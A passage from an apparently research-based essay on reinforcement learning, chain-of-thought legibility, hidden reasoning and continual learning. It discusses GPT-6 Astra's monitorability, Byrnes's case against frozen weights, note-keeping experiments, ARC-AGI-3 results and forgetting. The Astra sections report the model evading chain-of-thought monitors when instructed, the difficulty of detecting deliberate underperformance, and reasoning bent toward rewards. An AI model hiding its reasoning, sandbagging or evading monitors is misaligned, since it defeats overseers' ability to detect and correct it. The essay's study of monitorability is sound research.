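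OpenAI and outside observers disagree about the cause. The company says Astra's control over its reasoning increased during RL, which had not happened with previous models. It is fairly confident that it did not grade the chain of thought in any significant way, and quite confident that architectural changes are not responsible. The increase in control correlates with Astra's ability to solve problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI's researchers have attributed the overall decline to a jump in intelligence.

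*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that greater ability explains much of the decline but doubts that it explains all of it. The author would have expected a horizon of 5 to 9 minutes without written reasoning, given Astra's general ability. The author also notes that an OpenAI paper from March found that RL *reduced* models' control over their reasoning, and suggests that newer training data may contain many descriptions of AI companies monitoring chains of thought.

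Another outside test makes it less likely that contamination explains the whole jump. In *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, models had to track variables through a chain of additions without writing any reasoning. Astra's 50% horizon was about four times GPT-5.6 Sol's. The author says this result doesn't by itself prove anything about Astra's architecture.

In his essay, published three days after the release, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He named the same two abilities as causes and added a third, that models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool calls. Developers have to supervise many of those messages and calls, and training on them can affect how the model reasons elsewhere.

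### Do the words do the reasoning?

These results raise the more basic question of how written reasoning helps. When the reasoning is in natural language, we can't easily check whether each step is valid or whether the answer depends on it. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using mazes. They trained small transformers from scratch on 500,000 examples, each containing a maze, a record of a search for a route, and the route itself. The records came from A\*, a standard algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore and repeatedly picks the most promising one. A program could therefore replay any record a model wrote and find illegal steps, such as moving into a wall.

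The researchers also trained a model on data that paired every maze with the search record from a different maze, so the records looked right but had nothing to do with the problem. On mazes without loops, this model solved 83.3%, compared with 79.9% for a model trained with the correct records and 10.0% for one trained only on routes.

They then trained the models further with GRPO. In the table, a record counts as valid only if every step is legal and the record leads to the route the model gave. The last two columns cover only the mazes the model solved.

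| Mazes | Records in training | Solved before RL (%) | Solved after RL (%) | Valid records before (%) | Valid records after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9 | 89.6 | 97.1 | 98.2 |
| Without loops | Unrelated | 83.3 | 99.5 | 0 | 0 |
| With loops | Correct | 56.2 | 89.1 | 81.1 | 43.4 |
| With loops | Unrelated | 89.1 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 |

RL improved the answers in every case, but on mazes with loops it nearly halved the share of valid records. That drop may be less serious than it sounds, because one illegal step makes a whole record invalid. If a record contains 500 steps and errors are independent, 43.4% of records will be valid when about 99.8% of steps are. The success of the unrelated records is harder to dismiss, because their content could not help with the maze. The benefit must have come from something else, perhaps the extra computation a model can do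 while writing more tokens. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the records matters more than their correctness.

The maze experiments are very different from ordinary reasoning, since most of the models had never learned a human language. The researchers report largely consistent results from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had learned one, but note that its earlier training makes those results harder to interpret.

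In arithmetic, by contrast, the intermediate results in a chain of thought helped models solve the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) removed everything except numbers and symbols from chains of thought, and the models did almost as well without the connecting words. Replacing the written numbers with special tokens that stored each number in a hidden form improved performance on five-digit multiplication but worsened it on another type of problem, which involved larger numbers.

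*State over Tokens* (2025) offers a way to understand both experiments. It distinguishes the reasoning tokens, which carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, from the reasoning text, which is how an English speaker reads those tokens. The tokens' role in the computation can differ from what the text means to a reader. For example, a model could store a partial result in a phrase that means something else to us, or write a sensible explanation that plays no part in the computation. *Position* (2025) goes further and urges researchers to stop calling these tokens thoughts.

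### Does RL reinforce noise?

Jose's experiment suggests that many unreadable tokens affect the answer, because accuracy fell by 53% without them. Some of the loss may have come from the gaps, since a model has little practice at continuing from a damaged chain of thought. But the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the unreadable tokens are noise.

Jose's other result, that legible attempts were about as accurate as illegible ones, doesn't contradict this. A model may rely on a garbled passage in one attempt and do the same reasoning in plain English in another. Illegibility would then neither help nor hurt accuracy, and it would be unclear why RL produces it.

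Drift could explain the unreadable text. As the policy-gradient calculation showed, tokens that have no effect on the outcome receive updates that average zero, so RL neither favours them nor keeps them stable. Each batch still changes their probabilities slightly at random, and because far more strings of tokens are unreadable than readable, a random change is more likely to harm readability than improve it. Only the penalty for leaving the reference model and any reward for readable text counteract this drift, and R1-Zero had a weak penalty and no readability reward. The same would apply to wording that matters only for the information it carries, since other wording could carry the same information.

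So RL can let some noise accumulate, and Jose lists leftover tokens that no longer serve a function among the possible explanations. But this noise didn't stop the models from learning. R1-Zero's accuracy on the mathematics exam rose about fivefold during the same training that left its reasoning hard to read. Accuracy on new problems is a much better guide than readability to whether the reward is reinforcing the behaviour it should.

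### Is the drift a sign of a goal?

A defender of token-level RL can use the same findings as evidence for goals. On this view, outcome rewards shape reasoning to get results, and a model that drops ordinary English for whatever works is being optimised towards an end. DeepSeek's language reward slightly reduced performance, which fits this account because a restriction on wording would have no effect if the wording were irrelevant. Chen and colleagues also found that models learned to exploit the hints almost every time without learning to mention them, which fits because only the exploit earned a reward.

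Pachocki describes a more worrying case, in which a model whose reasoning seems well intentioned can learn to bend that reasoning to reach an objective if developers train it hard enough on very difficult objectives. He thinks recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model probably included an example. The reasoning would still be readable, and might sound principled, but the reward would determine what the model did.

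However, drift alone is weak evidence of this kind of optimisation. Random changes could also make text unreadable, and Jose found no sign that illegible attempts did better. To show that the drift was useful, researchers would have to force a model back to plain English, give it time to adapt, and measure whether it still did worse with the same number of tokens. DeepSeek's result comes closest to this test, but the company describes the loss only as slight.

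Even a clear result would be about the training process and not the finished model, whose goal-directedness researchers can test without reading its reasoning. Unreadable reasoning therefore doesn't support critics who say that language models lack goals. It does remove some evidence that might have proved them wrong, because a plan written in plain English helps to distinguish a model that pursued an outcome from one that reached it by habit.

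### Why RL might favour hidden reasoning

Chains of thought might disappear if models could reason in hidden vectors, the lists of numbers that a network passes between its layers. One argument is that RL will push developers to build such models.

Transformers replaced recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from each token to the next, because transformers are much faster to train on large amounts of text. During pretraining the whole document already exists, so a transformer can process all its positions at the same time. A recurrent network has to go through them in order, because each hidden state depends on the previous one. In RL, however, any model has to write each token before it can start on the next, so the transformer loses much of its speed advantage.

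Suppose a recurrent network takes ten times as long as a transformer to pretrain but the same time to do RL. If a fraction $r$ of the transformer's training time goes on RL, the recurrent network takes

$$10(1-r) + r$$

times as long overall. That is 9.55 times when RL takes up 5% of the transformer's training time, 5.5 times at 50%, and 1.9 times at 90%. The penalty shrinks as developers do more RL, and at some point the benefits of a hidden state might outweigh it. One benefit is capacity. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 5,000 numbers at 16 bits each has room for 80,000, although a network would use only part of that.

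The calculation overstates the case for recurrence, because only the writing in RL has to happen in order. Once the answer is written, a transformer can compute the update for all its tokens in parallel, as in pretraining, and a recurrent network can't. Even with this bias, the recurrent network is more than five times slower when time is split equally between pretraining and RL. The argument is a reason for developers to reconsider recurrence as RL grows, but it doesn't show that switching is worthwhile yet.

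### How far hidden reasoning has come

Reasoning can also be hidden because the model never writes it down. Hao and colleagues (2024) proposed having a model feed its final hidden vector back in as its next input instead of writing a token. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that this lets a model carry out much longer calculations without writing anything people can read, unless researchers find a way to translate the vectors.

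Another form is recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. The model passes each token through the same block of layers several times before it produces output. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues built a 3.5-billion-parameter test model of this kind and found that extra loops improved its scores on reasoning problems.

OpenAI has used looping in part of Astra. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that studies have found looped transformers can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said that the company had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible, and Astra still writes a chain of thought. Several safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

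Astra doesn't confirm the argument about RL, because a looped transformer avoids most of the pretraining penalty that RL is supposed to make tolerable. The loop runs through the layers rather than along the text, so the model can still process every position of an existing document at the same time. Astra does show that a leading developer will accept some hidden reasoning, and Kahn's account of the benefits suggests that cost is reason enough.

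### Reasons to keep the text

Apart from any safety benefit, written reasoning makes token-level RL simpler. This kind of training relies on sampling each reasoning token with a known probability, but a hidden vector is normally not sampled. If a model reasoned entirely in hidden vectors, eight attempts at a question would share the same reasoning and could differ only in their sampled answers, so GRPO would have much less to compare. Developers could add randomness to the vectors or send gradients back through the whole hidden calculation, but either would complicate training.

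Text also lets a model draw on what it learned in pretraining, because the training data contains a great deal of human reasoning written in text and none written in a network's hidden vectors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that chains of thought are probably still fairly interpretable because pretraining has so far shaped them more than RL has. They warn that this may change if developers greatly increase the amount of RL. Finally, a model can pass text to a search engine, a person or a different model, none of which could use its hidden vectors directly.

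Companies have some commercial incentives to move reasoning out of text. Written reasoning uses tokens, and competitors who obtain it can train their own models on it, while hidden reasoning is harder to copy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, has called for an industry standard on monitorability because other companies might go further towards hidden reasoning even if OpenAI does not. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* supports a related proposal, that companies disclose how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow, and sets out a way to measure it.

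### Should an unreadable model go on learning?

Illegibility also affects whether a model should keep learning after release. A model with fixed weights behaves much as it did in testing, except in new situations. If its weights keep changing, the test results gradually go out of date, and developers need another way to notice that it has learned something harmful. Reading its reasoning is one of the best ways to do this. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the chain of thought was also one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack.

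This is a good reason for developers to be cautious about allowing continual learning, but it doesn't show that the model would fail to learn. A model could get steadily better at its job while nobody could tell how, and the worry would matter more as the model improved. The worry also isn't specific to RL, because a model that updated itself by imitating its users would make old test results just as unreliable.

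The appropriate level of caution depends on what developers can monitor besides the chain of thought. OpenAI's monitors for Astra read its actions as well as its reasoning, and monitors that read only actions did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra sometimes evaded detection when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI also says that developers can't always tell from actions alone whether a model is deliberately underperforming or lacks the ability. This would be especially problematic for a model that is still learning, because developers would need to know whether its performance had dropped because it had forgotten something. OpenAI is also working on monitors that read internal activations, which might still work if the written reasoning became useless.

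Pachocki expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress in general. If he is right, some companies may keep their models' weights fixed after release because they can't supervise the changes, even if they know how to make continual learning work. The absence of continually learning products would then be weaker evidence about what token-level RL can do than it first appears.

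## Can a model with fixed weights keep learning from its context?

If a model's weights stay fixed after release, anything new it learns has to go into its context. Step 4 of the argument is that the model loses these lessons when its context is discarded. Optimists hope that RL can train a model once, before release, to explore, notice what works, write it down and use it later. The model would then learn using a method stored in its weights and keep what it learned in its context and notes.

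### Notes in place of weight changes

The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a simple way for a model to keep learning with fixed weights. When the model finishes a task, it writes a few short memories that every later instance will see, such as a company's preference for communicating in German. It also writes long documentation, which stays on disk until an instance needs it.

The essay estimates how long the space would last for a model that has a context of 1 million tokens and needs half of it for the current task. Ten tasks a day, with 1,000 tokens of memories each, would fill the other half in 50 days. If the model could compress each day's memories to 1,000 tokens, the space would last 500 days. A newer model could then inherit the memories and shorten them. Contexts may also get longer. Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference* says they are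 growing 30-fold a year, though it considers current ones too short for much continual learning.

Assistants already keep notes like these, but the notes are often not very good. According to the essay, they are hard to write because a model has to work out which things it knows only from its context, and then predict how a fresh instance will react to each note. The essay suggests training this skill with RL. After a task, the model would write its notes, and new instances would use them to attempt further tasks. The reward would combine all the scores and subtract a penalty for long notes. Most of the later tasks would resemble the first, but about one in ten would be unrelated, so that the model also learns when to ignore a note.

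The author had not tested this scheme. The essay accepts that notes only supply information and that any gain in intelligence has to wait for the next model, but argues that notes are enough for most practical purposes.

### Byrnes's case against frozen weights

Steven Byrnes disagreed in a post in March 2026. His examples of real continual learning include AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which improved by playing millions of games against itself, and a teenager who spends 20 years becoming an expert. Such learners acquire new ways of thinking about a subject, build on them, and discover things nobody has shown them. Byrnes says that no system of notes could replace the teenager's 20 years.

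Byrnes's main argument concerns imitation. Suppose we train a transformer to predict an RL agent's moves while the agent learns an Atari game from scratch, then freeze the transformer and let it play. The original agent would keep improving for millions of moves. He thinks the transformer would not, even with every earlier move in its context.

The agent improves because an algorithm changes its weights millions of times, and each change builds on earlier ones. A frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of those changes in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads. Byrnes grants that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do this, because it could search all possible programs until it found the agent's own learning algorithm. Training a transformer searches a much smaller space, limited to what a transformer can compute with fixed weights.

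This post is about imitation, so it doesn't directly address a model that RL has trained to learn from context. But Byrnes says in the comments that no training method, including RL on checkable tasks, can teach a frozen model to keep learning in his sense. He gives the same reason as for imitation, which is that the only practical way to find out what millions of updates would produce is to carry them out, and a system that does so is no longer frozen.

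### A few updates in the activations

Byrnes accepts that a transformer can imitate a small number of weight updates, citing a 2022 result by von Oswald and colleagues.

Suppose the context contains $N$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct output $y_i$, and the model has to predict the output for a new input $x_q$. One way to do this is to train a small linear model with weights $W$, starting from zero, to minimise the average of $\tfrac12\lVert Wx_i - y_i\rVert^2$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

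$$W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top, \qquad Wx_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q).$$

The second formula is also a simple form of attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different positions. The formula adds up the earlier outputs, weighting each by how well its input matches the new one. With the examples $1 \to 2$ and $2 \to 4$ and a learning rate of 0.4, the prediction for 3 is $0.2 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 6$. The layer has in effect trained a tiny model on the examples without changing its own weights.

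More layers can carry out more steps, but a commenter on Byrnes's post points out that this limits the number of steps to roughly the number of layers, however long the context is. A network with 100 layers could imitate perhaps 100 successive updates this way, far fewer than a million.

### The linear algebra textbook

Byrnes often uses a thought experiment to show why this limit matters. Suppose developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a language model's training data. After training, they put linear algebra textbooks in the model's context. Could the model answer tricky questions that the books don't cover, and develop the subject further?

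Byrnes strongly predicts that a model with fixed weights could not learn linear algebra from a textbook in its context. Linear algebra consists of many connected concepts, and most sentences in a textbook link one of them to another. Such a sentence is "gobbledygook" to a reader who knows none of the concepts. A human student's brain changes as she reads over several weeks, so a sentence that meant nothing in the first week makes sense in the fourth, but the model processes every sentence with the same weights.

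The structure of a transformer makes the problem worse. Each token passes through the layers in order, and a layer can use what lower layers computed at earlier positions, but not what higher layers computed. If layer 50 works out what a matrix is at one point in the book, layer 10 can't use that result later. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps the model can perform one after another before it writes something (its serial depth). Byrnes thinks a reader has to understand matrix multiplication before eigenvectors, so a model that starts out understanding neither will run out of layers.

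A commenter, Alex, replied that writing removes this limit. Each token the model writes becomes input to the bottom of the network, so a conclusion from the top layers can reach the lowest ones. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can perform up to a million layer computations in sequence. Alex suggested that the model could write itself an explanation of each new concept in plain words. The stored activations for that explanation would then function much as updated weights do, because the model could use them to retrieve the concept when processing later tokens.

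Byrnes answered that the model's own explanation only adds more text to the books, which already explain that a matrix can be seen as a transformation. The model still has only one pass per token to understand the relevant part, so writing more text won't help if no text can explain eigenvectors within one pass.

Alex thought that such a text might exist for a model in the near future, and that RL could help the model find it. RL would favour explanations and analogies that suited the model's own early layers. It could also teach the model to notice when a passage wasn't helping and try another. Alex conceded that this might be messy and extremely inefficient, and that developers might need to design a learning algorithm deliberately. Another commenter agreed with Byrnes, because human learning involves a very long series of changes that seem unlikely to fit into about ten steps of forming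 new concepts.

Byrnes is right that a note is only text, but the model doesn't have to grasp the whole subject in one pass. It needs to produce a useful next step. Suppose the book defines an eigenvector as a direction that a matrix stretches without turning. To test the direction $(1,1)$ with the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix},$$

the model can follow the book's rule for multiplying, write down each sum, and get $(3,3)$. That is the original direction stretched by 3, so $(1,1)$ is an eigenvector. Every step uses arithmetic that is already in the weights.

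Byrnes wouldn't count this as understanding. He accepts that a model could follow the rules of a computer step by step without knowing what the program was for. The harder test is whether the model can decide which questions are worth asking, which may require using many new concepts at once. If each concept is built from three simpler ones, a concept six levels up expands into $3^6 = 729$ basic pieces. Someone who has learned the concepts in between can use the top one directly, but a model with fixed weights might have to unpack part of it each time. Good notes would reduce that work, but it is unclear by how much.

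According to Byrnes, nobody had run this experiment. His evidence was indirect. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, and people working on very new ideas report that models fall back on familiar ones. Models also seem to fail more often in unusual private codebases. These observations fit his view, but a model could also fail in a private codebase because it never found the right file, which better notes could fix.

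Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler case in *In-Context Algebra*. They trained transformers on problems about algebraic groups, which are sets with a rule for combining their members, and changed what each symbol stood for from one problem to the next. The models had to infer the meanings from examples in their context, and did so with near-perfect accuracy, even for groups they had not seen in training. A model with fixed weights can therefore handle symbols whose meaning comes entirely from context. But these models had trained on many other groups, so they already had a general grasp of the structure, which is what Byrnes removes. His prediction resembles the suggestion in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that learning from context probably recombines representations the model already has, while changing the weights could create new ones.

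### What theory proves

In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that has to answer immediately, with limited numerical precision, can only solve problems in a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$. These are problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input is.

A model with fixed weights has trouble tracking changes. Suppose someone repeatedly swaps two of five cups, and the model has to output where each cup ends up. No fixed transformer can do this for arbitrarily many swaps without writing out intermediate steps, unless two classes of problem that most theorists believe to be different are the same. If the model writes out the new order after each swap, every step is easy.

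Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) showed that if the number of written steps can grow in proportion to the length of the input, a transformer can solve the cup problem and every other problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in the length of the input, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Training a neural network for a set number of steps is one of those problems, so a transformer with fixed weights could in principle carry out gradient descent by writing out the calculations.

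This refutes only a stronger claim than the one Byrnes makes. He objects that doing this would be hopelessly impractical, and a rough calculation supports him. To copy the training of a network with a million weights for a million updates, a model would have to write at least $10^{12}$ tokens, assuming one token for each changed weight. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives the context capacity of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as about 2 million tokens, so the model would need about half a million times as much.

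The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. RL would have little to reinforce, because a model is very unlikely to start performing gradient descent by hand.

However, the same calculation doesn't show that learning from context has to be weak. An Atari agent starts with random weights and may need many thousands of updates to discover that a ball bounces. A language model already knows about bouncing balls, so it could write the lesson down after seeing one bounce, without copying another learner's updates. Byrnes's argument is strongest for subjects where the model has no relevant prior knowledge.

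Changing the architecture could also help. Byrnes agrees that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its hidden state could in principle use them as the weights of another learner. He doubts that training would ever produce this solution, or that the result would run efficiently enough to be practical. The looping in GPT-6 Astra adds serial depth to each token, but if the number of loops is fixed, so is the depth.

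### Copying a learner

In 2022 Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind published algorithm distillation, a method intended to do what Byrnes considers impossible. They recorded the learning histories of RL agents on many related tasks, from early failures to later successes, and trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. On new tasks of the same kind, the frozen transformer's performance improved as its context filled up.

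Critics objected that the tasks were too simple and too similar. If every task is to find a hidden goal in a small room, a model can learn a single routine of searching the room and then returning to wherever it found the reward. It would improve with each attempt but wouldn't have learned a general way of learning.

Byrnes makes a related objection to later work of this type. A model trained on recordings of an agent mastering a game can learn the agent's final strategy. It will then improve faster than the agent did, even if it hasn't learned how to learn. He proposes ending the recordings well before the agent stops improving. If the transformer has learned the learning algorithm, it should go on to do better than anything in the recordings.

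A commenter, glazgogabgolab, offered a paper on general-purpose in-context learning agents as a counterexample, and at first said that its agent had outperformed its teacher. Byrnes pointed out that the graph only showed the agent improving faster than the teacher during the period plotted. The agent's training data probably included later, better play by the same teacher. The commenter agreed this was probably right and became less confident about the paper's other results.

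The commenter's other example was OmniRL, a system trained on a very large number of randomly generated decision problems. Because the problems vary so much, it is harder for the model to rely on one memorised routine. According to glazgogabgolab, OmniRL adapts to standard tasks it has never seen and keeps improving as it gains experience. But it handles only problems with a limited set of discrete states and actions, and it does no better than a decent PPO agent trained on the task itself.

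A third commenter trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training runs lasted 50 steps, but the network kept learning correctly up to step 100. This task requires very little memory, only a count and an average for each machine, so it is far simpler than learning a new field.

Byrnes concludes that nobody has demonstrated the kind of in-context RL he cares about, in which a model finds complicated strategies it has never seen. The examples in this exchange give him little reason to change his mind. But OmniRL suggests that a frozen network can acquire a learning procedure that works outside its training tasks, at least for small problems.

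### Rewarding a model for its notes

RL doesn't use a teacher, so it avoids the problem of copying one. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train a language model to keep useful notes.

Chen and colleagues, mostly at Alibaba, trained a model on sequences of tasks in the same environment. After each task, the model rewrites a short text called a hint, which it sees when it attempts the next task. The reward covers the whole sequence instead of one task at a time, so hints that help with later tasks can increase it. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the hint changes.

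The training method is similar to GRPO. Each attempt at a task receives the average reward of that task and all later ones in the sequence, and each hint receives the average reward of the tasks that follow it (apart from a small reward for correct formatting). The baseline is the average for the same position in other runs.

Suppose two runs of four tasks have these results:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average of all four | Average after the first hint |
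|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Run B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Run A's first hint gets an advantage of about +0.33 and run B's gets about −0.33, although nobody has graded either hint. The first attempts get +0.25 and −0.25, although both failed. Training can therefore reinforce a failed attempt that uncovered something useful. Ordinary GRPO would treat that attempt the same as any other failure.

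The main test was a game in which the model has to cross a frozen lake on a grid without falling into holes. It moves by choosing A, B, C or D, but each new environment randomly assigns these letters to the four directions. A model that starts with holes on three sides therefore has a 75% chance of falling in on its first move. Once it has worked out which direction each letter stands for, it can record this in its hint for the next map.

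Before training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved about 18% of first tasks and 28% of fourth tasks. After training, it solved 45% and 76%. The rise on first tasks shows that the model became better at the game in general. The gap between first and fourth tasks also grew, from 10 points to 31, which better measures how much more the model was gaining from its own experience. It could not have memorised the answer during training, because every environment had a new assignment of letters.

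However, the model had little to learn in each environment. There are only 24 ways to assign four letters to four directions, so the model had to learn only $\log_2 24$, or about 4.6, bits of information. A useful hint could fit on one line. Byrnes would call this keeping track of information, and it uses ideas about direction and movement that the model already had.

In a second, somewhat richer game, the model had to combine elements to make a target. The recipes differed between environments, so its hints could include search strategies as well as known recipes. Training on both games at once also improved performance but was less stable.

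Chen and colleagues then tested whether the skill carried over to other settings. The model trained only on the frozen lake improved on larger maps, sequences of eight tasks, the recipe game and simulated computer-terminal work. The terminal result is hard to interpret. Later terminal tasks in a sequence went no better than earlier ones, probably because the tasks were mostly unrelated, but the model did improve when it retried the same task. Chen and colleagues say they don't yet know why training on a frozen lake helped with terminal work.

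The experiment is also relevant to step 2 of the argument. If each task in a sequence has its own reward, the number of rewards grows with the number of tasks, so rewards don't become sparser as the model works for longer. In early trials, Chen and colleagues found that summing the rewards into a single score for the sequence did not train the model effectively on the frozen lake.

If developers train a model's notes purely for usefulness, the notes may also become hard for people to read, a risk that *Prosaic Continual Learning* recognises. Rewarding short notes increases this risk, since a private shorthand would save space.

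### Remembering rewards without using gradients

An agent's memory can also contain the results of its past actions. The agent can then use these results to improve its choices, much as RL does, but without computing a gradient.

Suppose an agent has to find a customer's record, and its model gives a probability of 0.8 to browsing the menus and 0.2 to using the search form. A memory outside the model shows that browsing worked in 2 of 10 similar cases and searching in 8 of 10. Before the agent acts, a program can multiply each option's probability by $e^{\hat{Q}/\beta}$, where $\hat{Q}$ is the success rate in memory and $\beta$ controls how far the choice may move from the model's original preference. With $\beta = 0.2$, the odds of searching go from 1 to 4 up to

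$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times e^{(0.8-0.2)/0.2} \approx 5.0,$$

so the agent now searches about 83% of the time.

This formula also gives the best policy under RL with a penalty for drifting from the original model. If the success rates are accurate, the agent makes the choice that such training would eventually have taught it, and it can do so as soon as the results are in memory. Someone can correct a mistaken lesson by deleting its entry.

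The method helps only if the program recognises which past cases are similar and retrieves them, whereas RL in the weights can carry a lesson over to a situation that looks quite different. The method also chooses only among actions the model already proposes, so a frozen model that never proposes the search form will never record how well the form works.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether a system can learn something new while it works. It consists of small games without instructions. A player has to experiment to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games.

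The best frontier model scored 0.50% when the benchmark came out, according to the Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, according to the Foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. The Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra on the day of its release in September, each with a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages its context. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

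Both scores come from the same model on the same day. The Next Web stressed this in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) and warned against reading the difference as progress over time. The 62.7% score is fairer for comparing Astra with other models.

With the standard harness, Astra failed at many things it could do when other software managed its context. The weights were fixed in both cases, so the lack of weight updates can't explain those failures. Someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that a frozen model couldn't learn these games. We don't know which of OpenAI's features made the difference, or how well they would work on longer and less tidy tasks.

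The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months came from new models, and therefore new weights, but much of what improved was the ability to learn a game with those weights fixed. The optimists had predicted this, although we can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement was due to RL.

The result is much weaker evidence against Byrnes's linear algebra argument. The games rely on basic ideas such as objects, movement and cause and effect, which pretrained models already have. A player has to discover which of these ideas apply, but doesn't have to learn many new concepts that build on one another. Each game is also short compared with months in a job. The Foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra has artificial general intelligence.

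### How much does a job require?

Byrnes and his opponents agree more than they appear to about ordinary work. Byrnes says a person who had read as much code as a language model could complete METR's eight-hour tasks without learning anything new, because he doesn't count combining familiar ideas in new ways as learning. Alex argues that pretraining covers so much that models may have little left to learn on the job, even in AI research.

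On this view, a new employee spends the first months learning mostly facts and habits, such as where the files are, who approves what, and which failing test to ignore. A model can write these down in words it already understands. The frozen lake and ARC-AGI-3 experiments suggest that models can learn them with fixed weights, and that RL can make models better at doing so. This meets the definition of continual learning as long as the notes last and the agent keeps improving. It doesn't meet Byrnes's definition, and step 4 is false as a general claim unless we adopt his.

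Byrnes's objection still applies when the work itself creates new concepts. He imagines a large group of experts who are shut away for 100 years and emerge with whole new sciences. If the experts were frozen language models, their later discoveries would rest on concepts that existed only in their notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* would have a new generation of models inherit those notes every few months. If developers also trained each generation on the previous generation's discoveries, the concepts would gradually enter the weights. But that adds the weight updates that Byrnes considers necessary, although in large batches. He accepts that a system that repeatedly trained on its own discoveries would be a true continual learner in form, but he doubts that it would get very far.

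## Can reinforcement learning keep changing the weights without erasing old abilities?

The weight updates that Byrnes considers necessary can continue after release, because a developer can keep applying the policy gradient for as long as the model receives rewards. But a network that keeps training can lose abilities it already had (catastrophic forgetting) or become steadily worse at learning anything new (loss of plasticity).

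### What goes wrong in long training

A network uses the same weights for everything it does, so an update that improves one skill can damage another. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) demonstrated this with a small network that had learned from pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing. They then trained it on the digits alone to tell even from odd, counting any even digit as a correct answer to a picture of a 4. As the network improved at this, it got worse at recognising clothing. It lost that ability quickly under supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a network to imitate answers from an outside source, and much more slowly under RL, which rewarded it for getting even or odd right.

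Loss of plasticity appears over a long series of tasks. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network to tell two kinds of photograph apart, then another two kinds, and so on. The network reached 89% accuracy on an early pair but only 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model. The score covered only the current pair, so forgetting the earlier ones can't explain the decline. The researchers preserved the network's ability to learn by continually resetting a few of its least-used units.

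A language model that learned on the job for years might run into the same problem. The language-model experiments below use at most five tasks in a row, so they give evidence about forgetting but very little about plasticity.

### How much less RL forgets

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For RL, they used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no penalty for drifting from the original model. They tested the language model for forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

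Gentler training usually makes a model forget less but also learn less, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. With RL, scores on old tasks hardly changed as the new skill improved. Models trained with SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by losing old abilities. In mathematics, even a small improvement from SFT came with a sharp drop in scores on old tasks.

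In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with other models and tasks. They trained each model on one task and measured its average drop in performance on the others and on separate tests of mathematics and safety. For SFT, the correct answers came from a much larger Llama model. Each cell in the table gives the gain on the new task followed by the average drop elsewhere, in percentage points. A negative drop means the model improved elsewhere.

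| Model and method | Arithmetic puzzles | General knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 25.5 / 36.4 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.2 / 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 60.4 / −0.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | 10.4 / 29.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 24.2 / 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | 29.2 / −0.3 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 17.0 / 0.2 |

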